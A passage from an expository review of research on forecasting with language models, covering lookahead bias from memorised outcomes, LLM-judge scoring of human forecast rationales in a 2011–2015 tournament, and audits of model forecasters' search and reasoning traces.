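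Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) for one current model, GPT-5.5, at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with live forecasts by related models. Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. Comparing GPT-5.5 with two models from other companies gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Three other models also had no significant jumps in this second comparison, but it could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.05 to 0.11.

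### Testing memory directly

One way to check whether memory influenced a particular forecast is to ask the model what it remembers, since a jump in average scores can't show this. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models' recall of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. The models recalled entertainment events best, but sometimes claimed to recognise an event and then got the outcome wrong.

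In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) use the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated answer. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence in its recall, and it fell almost to zero for dates after the training cutoff.

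Gao and colleagues then checked whether this memory affected forecasts based on news headlines. The link between forecasts and returns was about 32% stronger when recall was one standard deviation higher. This pattern disappeared after the training cutoff, as we would expect if memory were the cause, but recall was then near zero, which left little variation to test.

Such questions need a fair baseline. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth was above 2%. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a quarter with growth above 2% than to one without, where guessing should score 0.5. Models that couldn't have seen most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, apparently from general associations with dates and eras. Six of seven modern models beat a baseline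 that had no access to the outcomes, so those six probably remembered some outcomes. It is unclear whether this improved their forecasts, because the estimated benefit was a few percent and the test could reliably detect only effects of at least about 9% to 13%.

Another approach is to change the prompt and see whether the forecast changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change. *Profit Mirage* (2025) alters the news and prices given to stock-forecasting systems and counts how often the prediction stays the same, a possible sign that the system is relying on memory. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) keeps the economic data but moves the forecast date far into the future. A model that uses only the data and its knowledge from before the cutoff date should give similar forecasts for both dates. None of the models passed, though a model might have legitimate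 reasons to be more cautious about a distant year.

One of their examples shows how little a rationale may reveal. They gave the model Kimi-K2 a few statistics from May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the US central bank's interest rate a year later. It forecast a rise from 3% to 5%, explaining this with the bank's behaviour in the 1990s and a steady series of quarter-point increases. The rate in May 2006 was 5%. The explanation contains no leaked fact, and the forecast could have come from the stated reasoning, from memory or from both.

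## Studies of which written rationales go with accurate forecasts

People in a live tournament can't have memorised the outcomes, so their rationales are a good place to look for a link between how someone explains a forecast and how accurate it is. Karvetski and colleagues studied 55,463 rationales from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used a language model to identify 60 patterns of reasoning in the rationales, then checked which patterns went with accurate forecasts.

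### Earlier studies

Earlier researchers mostly counted words. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 people on a public forecasting website. The accurate forecasters wrote longer explanations (about 69 words versus 47), with more numbers, more tentative language and less emotion. Phrases such as "based on the" and "it seems unlikely" were signs of an accurate forecaster, and "it will be" and "will continue to" were signs of an inaccurate one. A program given only the text identified a person's group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

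An earlier paper with the same lead author as the 60-pattern study tested the more specific idea that good forecasters compare the case with similar past events. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2019 question about North Korean missiles. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise the second kind of rationale from words such as "average", "last" and "year". In the 2011–2015 tournament, its output correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.32, higher than any other text measure they tried.

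Spotting words is a limited test because a rationale can contain all the words that go with accurate forecasts and still be a bad argument. An example is "Parliament was late last year, and late and timely years average out, so a timely budget is due."

### Sixty patterns and one score

Karvetski and colleagues wrote plain-language definitions of 60 patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and used an LLM judge to recognise them. Before scoring the full dataset, they predicted whether each pattern would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

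Many of the tournament's rationales were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only the first rationale each person gave on each yes-or-no question, and dropped any with fewer than ten words. Half of the rest had 35 words or fewer.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt contained one rationale, the forecaster's probability, the question, its resolution criteria and the date. In a single request per rationale, GPT-4o scored every pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present or mixed) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring all the rationales cost about $400, or 0.7 cents each.

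A regression then turned the marks into a single score. Each pattern gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the marks. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the measured accuracy. The version used here, called LASSO, adds a charge for large weights, so it minimises

Σ(accuracy − score)² + λ × Σ|weight|

where λ sets the size of the charge. A pattern that barely helps isn't worth its charge, so its weight drops to exactly zero. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers fitted the weights for single forecasts on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test.

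The researchers dropped the ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including assessing a source's reliability and breaking a question into smaller ones. Of the other 50, 19 kept a weight for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts and 20 for predicting forecasters' accuracy over a season. The table shows six of them. Each weight is the change in accuracy associated with a rise of one standard deviation in a pattern's mark when the other marks stay the same.

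| Pattern | What the judge looks for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The text favours the outcome with the highest probability, and is about as uncertain as the number | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | The forecaster takes account of the time left before the deadline | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Statistical Reasoning | The forecaster uses past cases or data, for example to find a base rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
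| Extreme Confidence | The text says the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | The forecaster favours one outcome and cites evidence for it without looking for evidence for others | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | The forecaster reduces a complex situation to a simple view | −0.005 | −0.036 |

Individual weights need careful interpretation because many patterns overlap. Statistical Reasoning has a tiny weight, but Inside View, which means ignoring past cases, also has a weight of −0.027 for forecasters. More surprisingly, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight (0.011 for single forecasts), although this is close to the definition of Extreme Confidence.

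The marks also don't reflect many of the faults a rationale can have. The sound rationale for Norland's budget, which cites 16 timely budgets out of 20, would probably get a 2 for Statistical Reasoning. The rationale that cites an invented agreement and a made-up record of such agreements might also get a 2, because the judge only reads the text and doesn't check its facts. A forecaster who copied a market price and wrote reasons afterwards would get the same marks as an honest one who used the same words. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that rationales may contain after-the-fact justifications, and that forecasters may leave out reasons that are hard to put into words.

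### How well the score predicts accuracy

The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's, using the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts as the crowd's forecast. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging results over a season of at least ten questions, relative to other people on the same questions.

The score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, so it accounts for about 4% and 26% of the variation in accuracy (the squares of the correlations). Even a perfect measure of reasoning would correlate weakly with accuracy on single forecasts, because single outcomes are so noisy. In a preregistered comparison, a score built the same way from 122 older text measures had correlations of 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

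For 34 of the 36 individual patterns with a clear link to forecasters' accuracy, the link was in the predicted direction.

The 0.51 correlation may partly reflect how the organisers ran the tournament. One of the larger weights for forecasters (0.025) is on agreeing with a teammate, which only people in teams could do. The organisers assigned people to teams or to work alone, and those in teams were more accurate, according to the 2022 paper, so a high score partly identifies people who had teammates. The effect probably isn't large, because the correlation fell only to 0.46 when the researchers applied the same weights to a later study in which people wrote their rationales alone.

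The marks depend on which model gives them. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same rationales, the kappa between the two judges was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed well on whether a rationale used statistics or opinion polls, but on some patterns the kappa was below 0.2. The combined score varied less between judges than the separate marks did. With Gemini as the judge, the combined score's correlation with accuracy was 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

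Small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns, left 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's marks unchanged. But when GPT-4o marked one pattern at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of its marks stayed the same. It gave 497 of the 500 a 2 for Forecast and Rationale Misalign, whereas in the main run it had found at least some evidence in nearly every rationale that the text and number matched. The researchers suggest that seeing related patterns together helps the judge tell them apart. If so, a mark is meaningful only as part of the full list, and no pattern should be used alone.

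### Weak forecasts, strong forecasts and track records

The score is more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average. The gap was only 0.04 by the third group, and after that the score made little difference, with a gain of 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. When forecasters were grouped by score, accuracy kept rising through the top groups, but the largest gain was still at the bottom.

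Some of this asymmetry comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. If the crowd gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, nobody can beat the crowd by more than 0.01, but someone who said 90% does worse by 0.80. However, the score showed the same asymmetry in the later study, where the researchers ranked the forecasts on each question from best to worst, so a forecast could be as far above the middle as below it.

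They also compared the score with other predictors of accuracy, such as a forecaster's results in the previous season. The table gives average correlations over three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Pattern score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
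| Older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is clearly the best guide to who will forecast well. The 0.55 slightly overstates how well the rationales predict accuracy, because the score for forecasters in this comparison combined the patterns with the number of questions each person had answered, and the accuracy measure gave more weight to people who answered more questions.

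The score is useful because it works for someone without a track record. But a newcomer's first rationale provides only the weak evidence in the first column. The 0.55 comes from averaging the marks over at least five rationales per person.

This difference mattered when the researchers tried to improve a crowd's forecast by keeping only the best of the first 30 forecasts on a question. Selecting people with good records or high average rationale scores helped, but selecting the forecasts with the best individual rationales did little. The rationale score is good for identifying bad forecasts, but most of those already have little effect on the median.

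### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform read selected rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. They used a checklist from the tournament's training materials, which covered habits such as looking for comparable cases and considering other people's views. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings of 5,190 rationales.

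The average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the pattern score for the same rationales correlated at 0.23. For the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, the correlations were 0.40 for the average rating and 0.50 for the pattern score, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

Readers gave longer rationales higher ratings, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating and −0.03 with its accuracy. (With the square root, going from 25 to 100 words counts as much as going from 100 to 225.) Readers barely penalised extreme confidence, although it had the largest weight of any pattern when the researchers predicted accuracy in this sample. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017)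 had already found a different bias. Readers preferred comments that mentioned business dealings or material things, although these comments were no more useful in practice.

Length doesn't account for the whole gap between the ratings and the score. If we subtract from each rating the part that length predicts, the correlation with accuracy becomes

(0.07 + 0.62 × 0.03) ÷ √(1 − 0.62²) ≈ 0.11

which is still only half of the score's 0.23.

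Disagreement between readers doesn't explain it either. Individual readers disagreed a lot. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33. But averaging removes much of this noise. If any two readers' ratings have a correlation of r, the averages from two separate groups of k readers should have a correlation of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.33 and about 11 ratings per rationale, this gives 0.84, so a second group of readers would have ranked the rationales in much the same order. The readers shared a preference for long, factual explanations, which was a poor guide to accuracy.

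The two LLM judges agreed with each other more than the human readers did. But the judges checked for narrowly defined patterns, while the readers had to give one overall rating, so the levels of agreement aren't directly comparable.

### A second dataset

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics study, participants answered 24 numerical questions that resolved in summer 2025. They gave a middle estimate and a range instead of a probability, and wrote their rationales before any discussion. Other participants then rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues scored 42,809 of these rationales with the weights from the earlier tournament.

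| Correlation with accuracy | Pattern score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2011–2015, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

A serious worry about the old data is that GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, may have been trained on the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015 and given lower scores to people who got them wrong. The new data avoid this problem because the outcomes are from 2025. The new correlation of 0.16 is close to the 0.19 for all the old rationales, so knowledge of the outcomes was probably not the main reason the scores correlated with accuracy, although the two studies measured accuracy differently.

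This time human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts. The researchers give a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but their test treats the 42,809 forecasts as independent, when they depend on the outcomes of only 24 questions. If one outcome was surprisingly high, everyone who had guessed high did well on that question, whatever they had written. A different set of 24 questions could easily reverse the order.

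Readers still tended to give longer rationales higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating. Ratings can therefore be biased towards length and still carry some information about accuracy.

### The probability in the judge's prompt

GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability, but the human readers in the first dataset saw only the text. The older text measures didn't use the probability either. This could explain part of the advantage of GPT-4o's score over both, because the probability is informative by itself.

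If the crowd correctly gives an event a 10% chance, someone who says 60% can expect a Brier score 0.25 worse than the crowd's, since (0.6 − 0.1)² is 0.25. A judge with a rough idea of what is likely could predict this without reading the rationale. The forecasts in the lowest-scoring group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average. If the crowd's probabilities were about right, these forecasts typically missed them by 36 percentage points (the square root of 0.13). Many of them must have looked odd even without their rationales.

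Forecast and Rationale Align has the largest positive weight of any pattern, both for single forecasts and for forecasters, and marking it requires seeing the forecast. GPT-4o's own estimate of the event's probability may affect that mark. If it would give the event 10%, it may be more likely to mark a rationale as not supporting a forecast of 60%.

In the paper's appendices, Karvetski and colleagues changed the order of the patterns, the format of the marks and the number of patterns per request, but they didn't test a prompt without the probability. They also don't report whether the readers in the 2025 study saw the forecasts. If those readers did, that might help explain why human ratings did better there.

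A test would be cheap, at about $400 per full run. One run could show the rationale without the probability, and another could show the probability without the rationale. A third could pair each rationale with another person's probability for the same question. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) uses a check like the third on a model that forecasts numerical series. An LLM judge grades how well the model's reasoning supports its output, then grades the same reasoning against the output from a random other case. True pairs scored well above random ones, so the judge was responding to the match between reasoning and output.

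Nobody can assess whether a rationale is sound without knowing which number it is meant to support, so showing the judge the probability isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who wants to screen out bad forecasts should use both the text and the number. But until someone runs the test, the gap between 0.23 and 0.07 is weak evidence that an LLM judge reads rationales better than people do.

### Teaching people the patterns

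Good forecasters might write a certain way even if writing that way doesn't improve forecasts. An experiment in the tournament helps to separate correlation from causation. The organisers randomly chose some forecasters for training in probability, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who didn't.

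The trained forecasters wrote longer rationales than the untrained group (43 words against 29). Even after an adjustment for length, they scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning. But their accuracy was almost the same as the untrained group's (−0.12 against −0.13, where higher is better).

The experiment, with 413 people, was too small to rule out a modest benefit from training. It was likely to detect only a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, and the 2022 paper found a small gain from training in a larger sample from the same tournament. The experiment still shows that a group's rationales can improve on several markers while its accuracy hardly changes.

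Grading people on their rationales had a similar result. In the last season, the organisers judged some forecasters by how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not by their accuracy. Among trained people who worked alone, those judged on their rationales wrote an average of 62 words per rationale, compared with 46 for those under the ordinary rules. Their average accuracy score was 0.00, compared with 0.01 for those under the ordinary rules.

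### Rationales written by models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Explanation Quality Markers on rationales written by models. The score would probably work less well on them, because it is most useful for identifying people who rely on gut feeling, oversimplify or write a few vague sentences, and models rarely write like that. Most of their rationales may land in the top groups, where the score barely separates better forecasts from worse ones.

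Models can also produce these patterns when prompted. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested whether this improves their forecasts. Asking for a base rate first improved the Brier score by 0.011, and asking the model to reason in frequencies improved it by 0.014, but neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, the kind of step-by-step updating in the Norland calculation, made the score worse by 0.03, which was significant. If a developer rewarded these patterns in training, their presence would be even weaker evidence of good judgement.

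*LLM-as-a-Prophet* used an LLM judge to grade models' rationales from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the use of evidence and the treatment of uncertainty. GPT-5 averaged 3.88, o3 averaged 3.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.73. As a check, people rated the reasoning on 170 events without seeing the judge's marks, and their ratings differed from the judge's by an average of 0.42 points. However, if most rationales deserve something near 4, a judge that gave every rationale 3.8 would also come close. The check would be more convincing if the paper reported whether people and the judge agreed on which rationales were better.

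A fair test of the markers would compare rationales by the same model. In a mixed set, newer models might both show more of the markers and forecast better, and the score would then only separate newer models from older ones. The judge would also need to not see the outcome. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of football forecasts, a model labelled 1,456 rationales by what they mentioned, such as injuries, betting odds or generic unsupported claims. It was not given the match results, the accuracy of the forecasts or the names of the models that wrote them.

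Even these labels record only that a rationale mentions something. *LLM-SoccerArena* notes that they don't establish that a claim is true, that the model used the source or that it affected the forecast. When models were free to search the web, the available traces showed a search for 84.5% of forecasts overall, but only 48.4% for one model.

Model rationales can be useful even without a score for their quality. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of models to estimate cybersecurity risks that human experts had already assessed. They read the rationales and reasoning traces and found that an ambiguity in the question had caused a systematic gap in the estimates for a ransomware scenario. When they removed the ambiguity and asked again, the estimates became consistent.

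## Audits of how model forecasters search and reason

The markers above apply only to a finished rationale. An auditor also reads the model's trace to check whether a right answer came from a valid process.

### WorldReasoner

A model that gets the right answer may have remembered the outcome, invented evidence or given a causal explanation that the evidence doesn't support. The *WorldReasoner* benchmark by Chi and colleagues therefore grades each forecast on its accuracy, its sources and its causal explanation.

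The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 248 from news reports and 97 from the prediction market Polymarket. The model can search only articles published before a simulated forecast date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution. It submits an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also submits a causal graph, which is a set of dated events with arrows from causes to effects.

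Grading the forecaster's sources and graph requires an answer key, which two models build once the outcome is known. The first collects articles and explains how the outcome came about. The second turns that explanation into a graph and scores each event's influence on the outcome. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that are also among the key's articles. Key-event recall is the share of the key's five most influential events that appear in the forecaster's graph with similar wording and a date within seven days.

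Suppose the five events that mattered most to Norland's budget were the farmers' threat on 27 November, a deal on fuel duty on 8 December, the committee's approval on 9 December, the end of the threat on 10 December and a failed opposition amendment on 15 December. A forecaster writing on 1 December who mentioned only the threat would have a recall of 20%, although the other four events had not happened yet. To do better, the forecaster would have had to predict them and roughly when they would happen. Low recall can therefore result from unpredictable events as well as poor reasoning.

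Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions. They dropped a model's answer if the question had opened before that model's knowledge cutoff, which left 525 answers in each setting.

| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
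| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search improved accuracy by ten points, but adding a causal graph reduced that gain by four. The last row shows how much accuracy and validity can differ. Models with live web access got the most answers right because they could often look up what had happened, but they recovered fewer key events than models whose search was cut off a day before the outcome.

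The next table compares right and wrong forecasts within each setting.

| Setting | Source precision, right / wrong | Key-event recall, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, no search | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Search | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and graph | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 70.1% / 64.8% | 15.0% / 12.9% |

Most of these gaps in source precision between right and wrong forecasts are small. With search alone, the quality of the sources would barely have helped someone tell the right forecasts from the wrong ones. The one large gap, 14.6 points with search and a graph, varies a lot by model. Gemini 3 Pro had a source precision of 74.4% when it was right and 45.3% when it was wrong, but DeepSeek V4 Flash cited slightly better sources when it was wrong.

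Part of the gap may come from the grading. The model that wrote the key had access to the outcome, so it may have collected fewer articles that pointed the other way. This omission would lower the source precision of a wrong forecast even if the forecaster had used the evidence well. Grading can't explain the whole gap, because the same key produced a gap of only 2.2 points for search alone.

The key also contains mistakes. Chi and colleagues paid people to check 492 of its events for accuracy, date, source and relevance. The checkers accepted 68.3% and rejected 23.0% for factual errors, most often because the cited article didn't support the event. If such errors are equally common among the five top events, a forecaster with perfect foresight would still have a recall of about 77%, so the errors don't explain scores near 10%. The strict wording rule explains a little more, since recall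 with search and a graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2% when Chi and colleagues matched events by meaning instead.

Their clearest evidence of invalid right answers concerns memory. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all 120 questions right but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its knowledge cutoff, which means it got about 83% of the other 65 right.

### The 150-trace audit

*WorldReasoner* measures how well a forecast matches a reconstruction of events. Chai and colleagues looked for errors in 150 traces from leading models on 30 live Polymarket questions, and sorted the errors they confirmed by hand into three categories. They describe models that overstate evidence, treat forecasting as a search task, reason illogically and change their probabilities without enough support. Traces with a confirmed error picked the right outcome about as often as traces without one.

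Two traces from models that they later trained show the models making such faults and correcting them. In one, the model had to forecast whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in the week of 31 August. It found a daily high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and checked when the market was created. It also saw that the market price favoured no, and it lowered its forecast in steps to 45%. The question resolved no. But if the shares had climbed above $188 later that week, the 98% forecast would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 despite the mistake behind it.

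The other question was whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of the television series *President Curtis*. The model's first forecast was 4% because the word is uncommon. It raised the forecast to 95% after its searches turned up a half-leprechaun central character and a high market price for yes. The question resolved yes.

A third published trace contains an error that is much harder to notice. The question was whether the food company Campbell's would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 per share, rounded to the nearest cent. The model assumed a bell curve centred on $0.385 with a standard deviation of $0.04, and calculated a 35% chance of at least $0.40. But $0.395 rounds up to $0.40, so the chance on those assumptions is 40%. The model later moved the centre to $0.39 and narrowed the standard deviation to between $0.025 and $0.03. That should have given 42% or 43%, but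 it submitted 34%. If 42% was right, the error worsened the expected Brier score by 0.0064. Detecting a gap of that size at two standard errors would take about 600 similar questions.

### What 30 questions can support

Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal process errors, but their sample is too small to support that conclusion. Suppose 75 traces had errors, 75 did not, and the true accuracy of both groups was 75%. If all 150 traces were independent, the observed gap in accuracy would have a standard error of 7 points, so the audit could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 65%, an audit would need about 325 independent traces in each group.

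The traces weren't independent, since about five were on each question and shared its outcome. In the worst case, all five would be right or wrong together, and either all five would contain errors or none would. The comparison would then be between two groups of 15 questions, with a standard error of 16 points. Comparing faulty and clean traces on the same question would help by removing differences in difficulty.

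Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it ignores how confident a forecast was. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, but a model overstates the evidence and forecasts 90%. It picks the right side as often as a model that forecasts 60%, but its expected Brier score is worse (0.33 instead of 0.24). Overstated evidence and unsupported updates are errors of this kind, so comparing accuracy could miss most of the harm they do to forecasts. In a separate test by Chai and colleagues on 126 questions, GPT-5.5 and an untrained Qwen model had identical accuracy (69.84%) but different Brier scores (0.205 and 0.221).

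The audit is therefore good evidence that faulty traces often end in right answers, but weak evidence that the faults do no harm.

### When more news makes a forecast worse

Some faults appear only when a model has more to read. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

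The four models' average accuracy was 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it. News raised accuracy on finance questions from 47% to 59% and lowered it on entertainment questions from 63% to 49%, though each category had only 25 questions. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.0% with news, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate.

The Brier scores are less trustworthy. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, the score would have been at most (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 25, or 0.34. Some of its confidence in "no" was probably entered as the probability of "yes".

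From the models' responses, Karkar and Chopra identified three ways in which news led to worse forecasts.

The first is definition drift, where the news changes how the model interprets the question. A model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, it interpreted MATS as an academic programme with a yearly application cycle and correctly answered yes. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With those in its prompt, the model interpreted the question as being about trucks and answered no.

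Rumour overweighting means treating speculation as settled fact. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model predicted no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it switched to yes with 65% confidence. The increase didn't happen, and a tariff of exactly 150% would still have made the correct answer no.

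One example of recency bias comes from a question about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model predicted that it would not, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days remained. When given news of record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, the model predicted with 54% confidence that the index would be above 6,050. It was not.

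The trucking error would have been an error whatever happened in March. The share-index case is less clear, because news that an index is close to a threshold is real evidence, and 54% may have been a reasonable forecast. If the index had closed at 6,060, the same revision would have looked like good use of the news.

### Audits of stronger models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a more recent audit of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On about a quarter of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could search. The traces for these failures showed familiar faults. Models preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, applied correct evidence to the wrong case, or followed a public consensus that proved wrong.

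Following the consensus is hard to call a fault. A forecaster who follows a consensus that is right 80% of the time will still be wrong on one question in five. An audit that starts from failures looks only at those questions, so it doesn't show how often the same habits lead to success.

The traces also show large differences in how much models look up. Across the eight models, the number of pages read per question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the improvement from search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it opened less than one page per question, and search raised its Brier Index by only 2.4 points. The correlation is only suggestive because it covers just eight models, and a model can also learn from the excerpts in its search results without opening a page.

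Cao and colleagues could audit individual steps in GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices because their harness records the multiplier for each factor. An LLM judge reconstructed what happened between the forecast and the resolution, then compared it with the model's factors. It rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Overstated factors were much more common than understated ones.

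The judge also looked for factors that the model had missed but could have found at the time, and concluded that the model had included 74% of the available factors. For forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026, a ceasefire involving Iran was a main cause of a market-wide rise. The model often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summaries, but made it an explicit factor in only about half of the forecasts.

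Even a perfect forecaster would score well below 100% on this audit, so these percentages are not ordinary error rates. Suppose a model starts from even odds and correctly applies a multiplier of 1.5, giving a forecast of 60%. The event will still fail to happen 40% of the time, and a judge who goes by later events may then decide that the multiplier pointed the wrong way or was too large.

### How auditors grade, and how the outcome biases them

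Auditors can check some faults against a source, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, but must use judgement for others, such as an update that is too large. Wang and colleagues used a filter to determine whether web pages were public before the forecast date. When they repeated 3,087 of these decisions at a higher reasoning setting, 95.7% stayed the same. Judgements about arguments tend to vary more, as they did between the two LLM judges in the tournament study of human rationales.

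An auditor can check each step of a mathematical argument for logical consistency, but forecasting, as Li and colleagues point out, has no single correct path to compare a trace with. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a way to grade research agents' traces more consistently. Three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 traces and revised their list of failure types until they agreed. A model then labelled all 800, and the researchers measured how well its labels matched the experts'.

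The choice of judge also affects what an audit finds. *RAudit* (2026) tests judges that assess reasoning without knowing the right answer. Stronger judges caught cases of models giving in to social pressure that weaker judges missed. Some traces were coherent but still rested on the same biased conclusions, which checking the steps could not correct.

Knowing the outcome can also bias people's judgement. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises two such biases that psychologists distinguish. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more likely than it had seemed beforehand. Experimenters measure it by asking people for probabilities, telling them the outcome and asking again. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. Researchers have found it in judgements of medical decisions, gambling and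 footballers' performances.

If Norland's budget passed, an auditor with hindsight bias would think the evidence had obviously pointed to yes and 80% was too cautious. An auditor with outcome bias would praise the rationale for the 80% forecast if the budget passed and look for mistakes in it if the budget failed.

LLM judges have similar weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that they may ignore logical errors and check only whether the final result is correct. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still failed the work because a supposed expert had falsely told it to expect a problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither an explicit warning nor a request to reason step by step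 reduced the effect of seeing earlier scores on a judge's grades, on the task where researchers tried them.

It is safer to withhold the outcome from the judge. Karvetski and colleagues left it out of their judge's prompt, and Chai and colleagues also withheld it when they built a rubric for training. But a judge model's training data may still include the outcome of an old question, which is another reason to seal the grades before the event, as the commenter from drug research proposed.

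Outcome bias probably doesn't explain the main result of the 150-trace audit, in which Chai and colleagues found no clear gap in accuracy between traces with errors and traces without. If the people who checked the traces knew the outcomes, they would have tended to find more errors behind wrong answers, which would have created a gap.

### How often accurate forecasts rest on faulty reasoning

None of these audits gives a reliable percentage of accurate forecasts whose traces contain errors, but such errors are probably common. Chai and colleagues say that current models often make them, and their results suggest that traces with and without errors are accurate equally often. If so, errors are as common among accurate forecasts as among all forecasts.

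Cao and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. If 34% of factors are the wrong size and the errors are independent, a forecast with three factors has a 71% chance of containing at least one such error. The true figure is likely to be lower, because their judge knew what had happened.

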